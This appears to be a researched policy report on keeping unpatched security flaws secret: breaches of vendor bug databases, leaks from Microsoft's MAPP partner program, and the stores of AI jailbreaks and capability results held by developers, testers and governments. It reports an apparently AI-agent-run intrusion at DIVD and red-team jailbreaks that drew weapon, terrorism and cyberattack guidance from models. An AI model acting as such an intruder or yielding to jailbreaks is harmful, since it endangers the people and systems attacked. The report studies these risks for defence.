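Until a stolen flaw is patched, a vendor has reasons to keep quiet about the theft. Most customers can't repair the product themselves. If the vendor announced the theft, the thieves would learn that they had only a short time to use what they took, and might use or sell it at once. The announcement might also attract other attackers to the product, or to the thieves as suppliers.

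The intruders may also still be inside the network, and an announcement would warn them to hide. Removing them can be harder than it looks. Microsoft attributed a later attack on its systems to Russian state hackers, and believed it had removed their access to the compromised accounts on about 13 January 2024. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reports that the hackers had a foothold by then and that Microsoft had still not contained them in March.

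The risk of attracting attackers is easy to overstate, though. A vendor can announce that someone has read its bug database without naming any bugs. Such an announcement would help other attackers no more than Project Zero's early notices do. The thieves know what they took, so secrecy mainly hides the theft from people who might defend against the use of the stolen bugs.

Before a patch arrives, those people can take a vulnerable service off the internet, limit who can reach it, watch it more closely or cancel holidays for the staff who will install the fix. Large organisations and governments are best placed to do this, and they are also the most likely targets of a skilled group. Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy in 2013, told Reuters that a thief with this information would hold a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers. Neither he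 nor Mark Weatherford, then a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, had known of the breach. Microsoft may have told others in the government, but these two officials, whose jobs included protecting American networks, could not prepare for attacks that might have used the stolen flaws.

In practice, none of the software makers announced a breach before it had patches. Mozilla announced its breach about a week after releasing a version of Firefox that fixed the last of the flaws the intruder could have used. F5 waited 67 days, with the US Justice Department's permission, and published its patches with the news. Microsoft decided not to disclose its breach. It had already patched many of the stolen flaws by then, and the former employees thought it had probably fixed the rest within months.

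The need to protect customers during repairs can therefore explain only a few months of Microsoft's silence, which lasted more than four years. Once the patches were out, an announcement would have helped the thieves very little and given slow customers a strong reason to install them. Organisations that had suffered unexplained break-ins in 2013 could also have searched their logs for signs that the flaws had been used. Many companies delete logs after a year or less, so by October 2017 most of these organisations could no longer check.

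Microsoft's silence also deprived other companies that kept bug databases of a warning. Mozilla's intruder was active by September 2014, more than a year after Microsoft discovered its own breach. If Microsoft had explained in 2013 that hackers were after bug trackers and that a password alone was poor protection, Mozilla might have tightened access to its tracker in time. Denelle Dixon, Mozilla's chief business and legal officer, said the foundation was open about its own breach partly to help itself and other companies learn.

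Disclosing a breach harms mainly the vendor, through bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, while its customers and competitors get most of the benefit. So companies will tend to disclose less than would be best for everyone. Microsoft had still not disclosed its own loss in May 2017, when it criticised the NSA for losing control of EternalBlue.

US rules have since narrowed a company's choice about disclosure. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule that took effect in December 2023 requires listed companies to disclose breaches that could hurt their business. The Justice Department let F5 delay its disclosure under this rule. Because the rule is meant to protect investors, it applies only when a breach matters to the company's finances. A theft of bug records could put millions of users at risk and still cost the company little. Disclosures under the rule can also lack detail. In the Russian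 case, Microsoft would not tell Fortune how many accounts the hackers had compromised. The rule does not cover non-profits such as Mozilla, or companies that have no shares on US markets.

A vendor has the best case for silence when it can fix the stolen flaws within weeks, sees no sign of attacks and has no temporary protection to offer. The case weakens with every week of delay and largely disappears once attackers are using one of the flaws, because secrecy then mainly keeps potential victims from protecting themselves. An owner who sets a public disclosure date at the start, before anyone knows how embarrassing the findings will be, is less likely to stay silent for years.

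### The Dutch institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is an independent intermediary that a researcher might turn to when a vendor ignores a report. Its volunteers find flaws in other organisations' products, scan the internet for machines with known flaws, and warn the people who can fix them.

DIVD was also short of money. Its accounts for 2025 record lower income than expected and a decision to stop paying its management team from 1 January 2026, which left a small budget for project staff. In another document, DIVD warned that temporary funding would end in 2026. It also wrote there that its findings could significantly affect international security, so it knew that it held material a hostile state might want.

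Intruders broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) in September 2026. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that staff noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, while DIVD's case list dates the incident from 22 September. If the earlier date marks the start of the intrusion, DIVD noticed it within about two days, far faster than the CIA or Trenchant noticed the thefts from them.

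The intruders got in through the institute's helpdesk software, using two flaws that had no fix at the time. More money might not have helped much at that point, since a richer organisation with the same software would have had the same flaws. The case supports CERT/CC's warning about flaws in tracking systems.

DIVD believes the attackers used an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Its evidence includes notes in the attackers' scripts that justified the actions, which a human attacker would have had little reason to write. An attacker could have planted the notes, but DIVD also reported that the intruders gained full control of the helpdesk system in seconds, which fits the use of an agent.

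No response team can step in within seconds. The institute said the damage was limited by the separation of its network into parts and by its staff's actions after they detected the intruders. Barriers between systems work even before anyone has noticed an attack. Tim Burke, head of a technology consulting firm, told Muncaster that organisations should settle in advance who has the authority to isolate systems and block accounts, since delays matter more when an attack runs at machine speed. This advice especially suits a body run by volunteers, whose best-qualified person may be at another job when an attack is detected.

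#### What the intruders reached and took

The intruders moved from the helpdesk system to other services, where they read data and copied some of it. In its early statements, DIVD confirmed that volunteers' data had been compromised, including their DIVD email addresses and possibly other contact details. It warned that someone might use these details to impersonate its staff. A vendor may well open the attachment to an urgent message about a flaw if the message carries a real volunteer's name.

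A larger figure came out two months later, when Touil (2026) reported in *DIVD Breach Exposed 15,409 Emails From Its CSIRT Ticket System* that the institute had confirmed the exposure of 15,409 email addresses from its incident response team's ticket system. That is far too many to be volunteers alone, so most of the addresses probably belong to outsiders who had written to the team or received its warnings.

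Theft of unpublished vulnerability reports would matter more to the public. Muncaster reports no confirmed theft of them, but also no assurance from the institute that they were safe. The intruders could have read some, because they controlled a system that handled the team's correspondence, and a message about an unfixed flaw often contains a full description of it. Segmentation may have protected reports that the institute kept elsewhere. Anyone who had sent the institute details of an unfixed flaw through the ticket system would have been wise to assume that the intruders had read them.

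DIVD's public case list gives only a rough idea of how much was at stake. It shows 12 open cases, two of which arose from the breach itself. Nine of the other ten concern flaws in named products, including electric car chargers and online systems for managing solar panels. One of these cases, covering 17 flaws in a maker's charging devices, has been open since August 2024. Open cases aren't necessarily secret, since the institute's website already describes the flaws in some of them. The list may also leave out reports that the institute was not yet ready to mention.

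Such an intermediary's lists of targets may be more useful to a thief than the unpublished flaws it holds. In 2025 DIVD notified the owners of 90,304 vulnerable internet addresses and warned about nearly 157 million leaked credentials. If it keeps those lists, a thief who copied them would know which machines to attack with methods that are already public. The volunteer data and email addresses that DIVD has confirmed as exposed would not give a thief that information directly. But because of this risk, an intermediary should delete lists of targets once it has sent its warnings.

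An intermediary also has fewer ways than a vendor to limit the damage from stolen reports. Microsoft could speed up repairs to its own products, but DIVD would have to tell each vendor that somebody might have read the report and hope that the vendor hurried. If a vendor did nothing, DIVD could only publish early or stay silent while a thief might be using the flaw.

#### How the institute told people

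DIVD's index of posts shows that it wrote about the breach on 24 September, the day staff noticed the activity, in a post titled *It was a matter of when, not if*. It numbered the breach and added it to its public list of cases, alongside the flaws it had found in other people's systems. On 30 September it published a fuller statement on LinkedIn but withheld some details to protect the investigation.

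Speed mattered because other organisations used the same helpdesk software. DIVD opened a separate case for the software's flaws and urged every user to update it or take it offline. The usual argument for waiting is that customers may be able to do little if a software maker announces the theft of its bug records before patches are ready. That argument hardly applied here, because DIVD could tell people exactly how to protect themselves.

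The institute published another post on 25 November, *Full disclosure, especially when it is us*. Two days later LeMagIT's *Artex* (2026) described the institute as sharing its experience to help others who might face attacks by AI agents. The size of the email loss also became public that month. An owner who discloses a breach on the first day has to accept that its first account will be incomplete, and that later corrections may look like concealment. DIVD's early warning about volunteer data understated the number of people affected, but it let volunteers, vendors and users of the helpdesk software take precautions two months before the count of exposed addresses came out.

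The four breaches compare as follows:

| | Microsoft | Mozilla | F5 | DIVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records involved | Database of critical, unfixed flaws | 185 restricted entries, ten with severe flaws still open | Part of the source code and details of undisclosed flaws | Volunteer data and 15,409 email addresses |
| Known use of stolen flaws | Attackers used some of the same flaws, source uncertain | One flaw, in an attack on Firefox users | None that F5 knew of | No confirmed theft of unpublished reports |
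| When the public heard | More than four years later, through Reuters | About a week after the last relevant fix | 67 days after discovery, with patches | The day staff noticed the activity |

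## Sharing findings with partners: leaks from Microsoft's early-warning program

The intruders at Microsoft, Mozilla, F5 and the Dutch institute read records that the owners meant to keep private. Owners also share such records with outsiders to give them time to prepare for attacks. Microsoft does this with its partners every month. In 2012 it expelled a partner after attack code leaked, and it has since investigated whether partners tipped off the hackers behind two large campaigns against its customers.

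### Who gets early notice, and why

Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month. Makers of security products used to study these patches, as attackers do, so their products could recognise attacks. In 2008 Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give those companies early notice of vulnerabilities. Van Horenbeeck explained in *Inside the MAPP program* (2012) that their protection had previously arrived hours or days after the patch. With early notice, it was usually ready at the same time.

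Members make security products such as antivirus software and tools that block network attacks. Membership is free, but members must sign a non-disclosure agreement and build their own protections from what Microsoft sends. Microsoft's current rules bar them from selling tools for attacking networks. The program had about 79 members in 2012 and about 100 in 2025.

Each month, members have typically received a technical description of every flaw, a procedure for spotting files or network traffic that would trigger it, and signs of an attack. Microsoft has also supplied proofs of concept so that members can test whether their products catch the attack. A criminal who obtained this package would have most of what they need to start building an exploit.

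In *MAPP* (2010), Matt Watchinski, who ran research at the security firm Sourcefire, described the work before and after the change. He recalled a Windows flaw from 2002 that outsiders knew almost nothing about. Before he could protect customers, he had to set up a test machine, find the fault himself and write a proof of concept. An engineer in that position might finish after the attackers, miss a second way of reaching the flaw, or fail altogether. Watchinski was writing on Microsoft's blog as a member of the programme, so he had some reason to praise it, but his account of the work is specific and believable.

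The program mainly benefits customers who install patches late, often because they want to test them first. A security product that blocks the attack in the meantime helps them a lot. The program does nothing against flaws that Microsoft hasn't heard of, and it helps little where the product can't detect the attack. For instance, antivirus software on a computer may be badly placed to stop an attack that arrives over the network.

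Van Horenbeeck's team tried to send members the data no earlier than they needed it, because longer notice leaves more time for a leak to do harm. Microsoft now has several tiers of members, with six hours' notice for the lowest, 24 hours for the next, and five days for experienced members that share data on attacks. A small invited group helps test the guidance. According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), some members could receive details two weeks ahead.

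The danger was obvious from the start. The newsletter Security Conversations says its writer warned in 2008 that a rogue employee at a member company would have access to what amounted to zero-days.

### The code that appeared in March 2012

In May 2011 the Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. He sold it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. ZDI checked the flaw and told Microsoft about it in August. Microsoft gave its partners the details roughly 24 hours before it released the patch on 13 March 2012.

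Microsoft warned customers to expect attack code within 30 days, but it appeared on a Chinese website almost at once. A Threatpost article copied by Vulners dates its appearance to the day of the patch, while Yunsun Wee, a director at Microsoft, wrote that the company learned of the code on 15 March. The code could crash a computer but not take it over. Specialists feared that someone would develop it into a worm, and a $1,500 reward was already on offer for a version that gave an attacker control.

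Auriemma recognised part of the code as his own because it contained the exact test data he had sent to ZDI, which he called "unique because I modified it by hand". Someone who had worked out the flaw from the patch would have written different data, so independent discovery could not explain the match. Microsoft's investigators had no such evidence after the 2013 theft of the company's bug database and could only compare dates.

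The data had passed through several hands, and other clues narrowed the list:

| Clue in the public code | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Auriemma's hand-altered data | Auriemma, ZDI, Microsoft or a MAPP member |
| A Microsoft case number and a build date of November 2011 | Microsoft or a MAPP member |
| Details that Microsoft had sent to members | A MAPP member |

ZDI denied being the source, and Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak* quotes its head as saying that Microsoft was comfortable with the denial. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure* reports that Auriemma, speaking before Microsoft had finished its inquiry, also thought the code had probably leaked on its way to the partners. He considered it possible that a Microsoft employee had leaked it or, less plausibly, that someone had broken in.

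On 16 March Microsoft said that the code appeared to match what it had sent to members. On 3 May, 51 days after the patch, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of network security equipment, from the programme for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft had also tightened its controls, though it didn't say how.

The leak probably did limited harm, since a patch existed by the time the code became public. But once his data was circulating, Auriemma saw no point in holding back the rest and published his full advisory, including his proof of concept. If a vendor loses control of one copy of a report, the person who found the flaw may no longer feel bound to keep the report secret.

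### What the marks could not prove

The clues in the table couldn't show which member had leaked the code unless Microsoft had sent out slightly different copies. Something else must have led the company to DPTech, and it has never said what. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* (2012) reports that Microsoft would not explain how it identified the firm or what the firm had done. Journalists could not reach DPTech, and its motive is unknown, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. The published statements don't establish whether DPTech leaked the code on purpose, one employee acted alone, or somebody stole it from the company.

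Microsoft may have used watermarks, small differences that make each recipient's copy unique. A person familiar with the programme said the company had used them at some point, according to an April 2021 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. With only seven places where either of two harmless versions would work, a file has 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, enough to give each of 79 members its own.

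Watermarks have limits that matter for anyone who would rely on them:

- Two members who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them.
- A recipient who describes the flaw in new words, or writes new code for it, leaves the mark behind.
- The mark identifies whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, so a member that has itself suffered a break-in can look guilty.

The person who put the 2012 code online left Microsoft's case number in it. A more careful leaker would have rewritten the code, and Auriemma might never have noticed. Confirmed leaks are therefore likely to be the careless ones, and the lack of other confirmed leaks since 2012 is weak evidence that members have kept the information secret.

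### Exchange in 2021

TechCentral reports that around 18 February 2021, Microsoft told the program's top tier of members about a critical flaw in Exchange, its software for running organisations' email. Microsoft released patches on 2 March. Between those dates, hackers broke into email systems on a huge scale, much of it on the last weekend of February. The attacks compromised more than 60,000 systems worldwide, and Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls Hafnium.

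People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry said it had focused on at least two Chinese members. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, some without being asked. Microsoft declined to discuss possible leaks and has not publicly named a culprit.

The surge came about nine days after the notice, which would have given someone time to turn a description into an attack. But the hackers could also have found or bought the flaw themselves, then rushed to use it because they expected a patch. Anyone who broke in before 18 February would have had to learn of the flaw another way. The dates justify an investigation, but without evidence like Auriemma's data in the attackers' code, they don't justify accusing a particular company.

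### SharePoint in 2025

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release a patch on 8 July. According to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, a Reuters report, Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. These dates were 14 days, five days and one day before the planned patch, so they probably correspond to MAPP's different tiers.

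The first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 7 July, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft attributes the early activity to two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that later deployed ransomware. The campaign breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency responsible for maintaining nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*.

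Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes Dustin Childs of ZDI, who concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere." He pointed to the timing and to how the attacks got past the patch issued a day later. Other specialists told The Wire China that it was very unusual for several groups to start using the same flaw at once. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but ZDI runs the contest where the researcher showed the attack. It was therefore among the parties that knew about the flaws early, and isn't a neutral judge of where a leak occurred.

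An attack one day before the patch is also not unusual in itself, since Kutscher estimates that exploitation in 2025 began a week before the patch on average. If the leak came from a member that received only the last notice, attackers would have had to build an exploit within hours. A leak from a member with two weeks' notice would fit the dates better, but Microsoft has not disclosed which companies were in which tier.

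The argument about the patch is weaker still. Microsoft links the attempts of 7 July to the two flaws it tried to fix on 8 July. Large-scale attacks using a variant that defeated the fix came to light on 18 July, according to Krebs on Security (2025), and Microsoft released an emergency update on 20 July. By 18 July, attackers had had ten days to study the first patch and see what it missed. The public record doesn't show that anybody knew how to get round the patch before Microsoft released it.

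Attackers may also have worked out the flaws on their own. Everyone who followed the contest knew that SharePoint had a serious weakness, so they knew where to look. Satnam Narang, of the security firm Tenable, noted that one researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini, and suggested that the hackers could have used an AI model in a similar way.

A leak, if proven, might explain why some organisations faced attacks before they could install any patch, but it would not account for all 400 victims. The incomplete fix of 8 July left everyone else exposed, including customers who had installed it promptly.

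Microsoft told reporters that there were "multiple working theories" about the cause and would not discuss what its inquiry had found. Beijing denied involvement in the hacking. The three cases differ mainly in the evidence that connects them to a member:

| | Remote Desktop, 2012 | Exchange, 2021 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known notice to members | About 1 day before the patch | About 12 days before | 14 days before |
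| Code or attacks appeared | Within 2 days after the patch | Before the patch | 1 day before the patch |
| Known victims | No public count | More than 60,000 email systems | More than 400 organisations |
| Evidence of a leak by a member | Unique data and Microsoft's markings | Timing | Timing |
| Result | One member expelled | No public finding | No public finding, but less access for some members |

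### When the law requires a member to talk

A company that signs Microsoft's non-disclosure agreement may also be legally required to share what it knows with its government. In 2021 three Chinese authorities issued rules requiring companies to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign intelligence, can read those reports. According to The Wire China, Microsoft noted that Chinese attackers used more zero-days right after the rules took effect. The increase is consistent with the suspicion that hackers get the reports, but it could have had other causes.

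It is less clear whether the 48-hour duty covers a flaw that a company learns about from Microsoft rather than finds itself. If it does, a member with 24 hours' notice could obey both the contract and the law by waiting until the patch was public and then reporting before the deadline, but a member with two weeks' notice would have to break one or the other. Microsoft can expel or sue a company, but a government usually has much more power over a company on its own territory.

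Some members also supply flaws to the state by agreement. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP in 2025. Twelve of them were official supporters of a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, and ten of those 12 were in a category that must submit at least 20 flaws a year, three of them critical. The companies could meet that quota with flaws their own researchers find, so the arrangement doesn't prove that they pass on Microsoft's, but a company that is running short may be tempted to.

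In July 2025 Microsoft cut back access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Instead of proofs of concept, those members would get a more general written description, and only when the patch came out. Microsoft's current rules give them six hours' notice before a patch, still without proofs of concept. Applicants must declare any duty to report flaws to others, and those with such a duty can't move up to a higher tier.

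Six hours is well inside the 48-hour limit, so the new rule largely removes the direct conflict between contract and law. Leaving out the proof of concept probably gives less protection now that AI models can build exploits. Members in countries without a reporting law can still be a risk. A former MAPP member told Bloomberg that many participants presumably have at least informal ties to their home countries' security services.

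Expelling every Chinese company would delay protection for the people in China and elsewhere who rely on their products. Adam Kozy, of the consultancy SinaCyber, thinks their membership gives the United States a better view of what China can do, although he also criticises Microsoft for weak oversight. Chester Wisniewski, of the security firm Sophos, similarly said that Microsoft uses the programme to its own advantage. Microsoft also wants to keep selling in China, which brought in about 2% of its revenue in 2020. Cary welcomed the restrictions as a "fantastic change". Microsoft has restricted what it shares with Chinese companies, but many of them, including Alibaba and Baidu, remain on its current list of members.

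### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

After the 2012 leak, some analysts asked why Microsoft had admitted so many companies. Infopackets' *Microsoft Suffers Major Security Leak* puts the membership at about 79 and reports the reply that a smaller programme would have led to complaints that Microsoft was hoarding security data.

CERT/CC's calculation for embargoes also applies here. Even if each of 79 members has only an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁷⁹, or about 55%. The same calculation applies to AI developers who share jailbreaks with each other.

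The 1% is an assumption, but MAPP's history gives a rough check on it. The programme had about 80 members over the 17 years from 2008 to 2025, or about 1,360 member-years. One confirmed leak is a rate of about 0.07% per member per year, and adding the two suspected leaks raises it to about 0.2%. The true rate could be higher than either figure, because careful leakers may escape notice.

| Members | At least one leak in a year, at 0.2% each | At 1% each |
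|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 4% | 18% |
| 79 | 15% | 55% |
| 100 | 18% | 63% |

Real members are not independent, since several may use the same insecure software or face demands from the same government. For example, 20 of the 79 might all leak together or not at all. If that group has the same 1% yearly chance of leaking as each of the other members, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 55% to about 45%, because there are in effect 60 separate risks instead of 79. But the shared software or government demands may also make the group more likely to leak. If the group's chance is 20%, the overall chance is about 56%, and if it is 50%, the overall chance is about 72%.

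An average rate for all members can therefore be misleading. If a shared legal duty makes one group much riskier, restricting what that group receives will do more good than removing the same number of ordinary members. If all members are about equally risky, only sharing with fewer members or sharing less sensitive data will help much.

The length of notice also matters, because a leak two weeks before a patch gives attackers far more time than a leak on the last day. Suppose, as an invented example, that 69 members of a programme get one day's notice and ten get 14 days. The first group holds each secret for 69 member-days and the second for 140, so the ten members with longer notice account for about two thirds of the exposure. Cutting their notice to five days would reduce the total from 209 member-days to 119. Expelling 35 of the one-day members would reduce it only to 174 and leave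 the customers of 35 companies without early protection.

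## Who keeps AI findings today, and what has already been exposed

Six AI companies can share jailbreaks and warnings about what their models can do through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This exchange works much like Microsoft's early-warning programme. Developers also keep their own test records and the reports that outside researchers send them, and government agencies and independent testers keep further records. Outsiders know roughly what these stores contain, but very little about who can read them or how well their owners guard them.

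### Developers, testers and governments

A developer probably has the fullest records on its own models, since it can test them with the safeguards off and knows which jailbreaks still work. Outside researchers add to these records through bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

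Such reports arrive anyway. SpaceXAI directs people with concerns about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If that message is still in a shared inbox, the inbox now stores AI findings, probably with weaker protection than a bug tracker.

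Independent testers can hold material from several developers at once. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A thief could learn about four leading developers by breaking into one much smaller organisation. METR has published more about its precautions than most holders have. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation (METR, 2026).

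The security firm Irregular has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A fault in its test set-up allowed models from all three to break into real computer systems. These incidents are not known to have exposed any test records. But *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. A developer that uses an outside tester may depend on the tester to detect and report a breach.

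Governments also collect attacks on AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has worked with the security firm Gray Swan on a red-teaming competition, in which participants try to attack AI models. NIST expects to receive the competition data, including the attack strategies participants submitted. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, so it presumably keeps similar records.

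### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and other ways to get past a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, with details of the likely attackers.
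- "Capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to act autonomously.

The exchange can therefore include both jailbreaks and dangerous-capability results. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. Before the agreement, the Forum had made more limited efforts, such as helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

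In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories", which suggests whole collections rather than single reports. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle questions about biology and cybersecurity that could have harmful uses. Sharing a repository lets five other companies check their models for the same weaknesses, but a break-in at any one of the six may then expose jailbreaks from several.

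The agreement lets recipients use the material only for safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. These limits can stop a member from using a rival's secrets to build a better product, but they don't protect against theft. Some permitted uses also require fairly wide access. Engineers who train a filter to recognise jailbreaks, for instance, need copies on their training systems.

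The Forum describes its exchange as secure and confidential, but in its announcements it doesn't say how many jailbreaks members have shared, where they store the material, whether the Forum keeps a central copy, how many employees can open it or what a member must do after a breach. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies without describing any. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much members use the exchange.

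*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The survey could easily have missed sharing through a confidential exchange, so it doesn't contradict the Forum. But outsiders have only the Forum's word that the exchange works well.

The exchange's most visible protection to outsiders is its small membership. If each of six members had a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year, one of the rates used above for Microsoft's partners, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1.2%. At the other rate, 1%, it would be about 6%. The Forum plans to bring in other AI developers and explore sharing with governments. With 12 participants, those chances would rise to 2.4% and 11%. These per-member rates may be too low for AI companies, because a spy agency is probably more interested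 in a leading AI developer than in a typical maker of security products.

### What bounty contracts keep secret

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that make a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

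Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in one company's model and suspects that it also works on a rival's. An attacker who found the same jailbreak could try it on every model, but the terms don't clearly allow the researcher to warn the rival, and the researcher would need the first company's consent to tell a government. That company could share the jailbreak through the Forum, but it doesn't have to, and developers outside the Forum might not hear about it.

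Some secrecy is reasonable while the developer works on a fix, but these agreements have no clear end date, unlike the embargo in coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms do more to protect companies' reputations than the public. Both have an interest in looser rules because they work with people who test models, but the terms they quote support their criticism.

There is a better case for keeping the model's answers secret permanently. If a model gave useful instructions for making a weapon, those instructions stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. That danger doesn't justify hiding the jailbreak's existence or how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would similarly let an agreement cover harmful answers and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

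Anthropic already uses looser terms for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced the suspension of access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

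Strict terms can also lead to the exposures they are meant to prevent. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can use them before any developer has a fix.

### FLARE-AI

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has usually had to find each company's reporting channel and fill in a separate form. On 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that can send one report to many organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

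Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept reports involving such material and directs those reporters to the proper authorities. Everyone else fills in six to about 30 fields. The tool then produces a report in a standard format and suggests recipients, which may include developers, government agencies and public databases. The reporter chooses which ones receive it.

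One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that build on their models. This lets people report AI flaws through an established intermediary, though the route is narrower than the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. At its launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

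Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaw reports would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep one. But each recipient of a report can keep a copy. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, telling all five is probably worth the added risk of a leak. Sending the full method to a public incident database while the jailbreak still works would help attackers. People reporting flaws therefore need to check the recipients FLARE-AI suggests before they send anything.

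### The study that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave. NIST ran the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks.

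NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, declined to comment. The sources are unnamed, but none of the reasons they gave was that the findings were too dangerous to release.

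Representatives of the companies that made the tested systems attended the exercise, so those companies may have learned of the flaws even though NIST did not publish the findings. Developers of similar systems lost more from this, as did anyone using the NIST risk framework that the exercise was meant to try out. Participants reportedly found some of the framework's categories too vague to be useful. NIST could have published that criticism and a count of the failures by type without explaining how to reproduce any of them.

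The findings could leak even if the report stays private, because about 40 participants know some of the methods, and NIST or its partner presumably still has the full list.

### What has got out

AI companies, their contractors and an independent tester have all had security incidents since 2023. No public account confirms that the exposed material included a jailbreak or a dangerous-capability result, though in some cases outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

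| Date | What happened | Jailbreaks or capability results exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker read OpenAI staff's internal forum | None reported |
| 2025 | Scale AI left clients' project documents open to anyone with a link | None reported |
| March 2026 | Hackers breached Mercor, a contractor to several developers | Not known |
| March 2026 | Anthropic accidentally released some source code | None reported |
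| Before 7 April 2026 | Anthropic left details of Claude Mythos Preview in a public database | Not known |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview | No records reported, but they could use the model |
| March and May 2026 | Attackers stole a METR access key, then tried to reach internal data | METR believes not |

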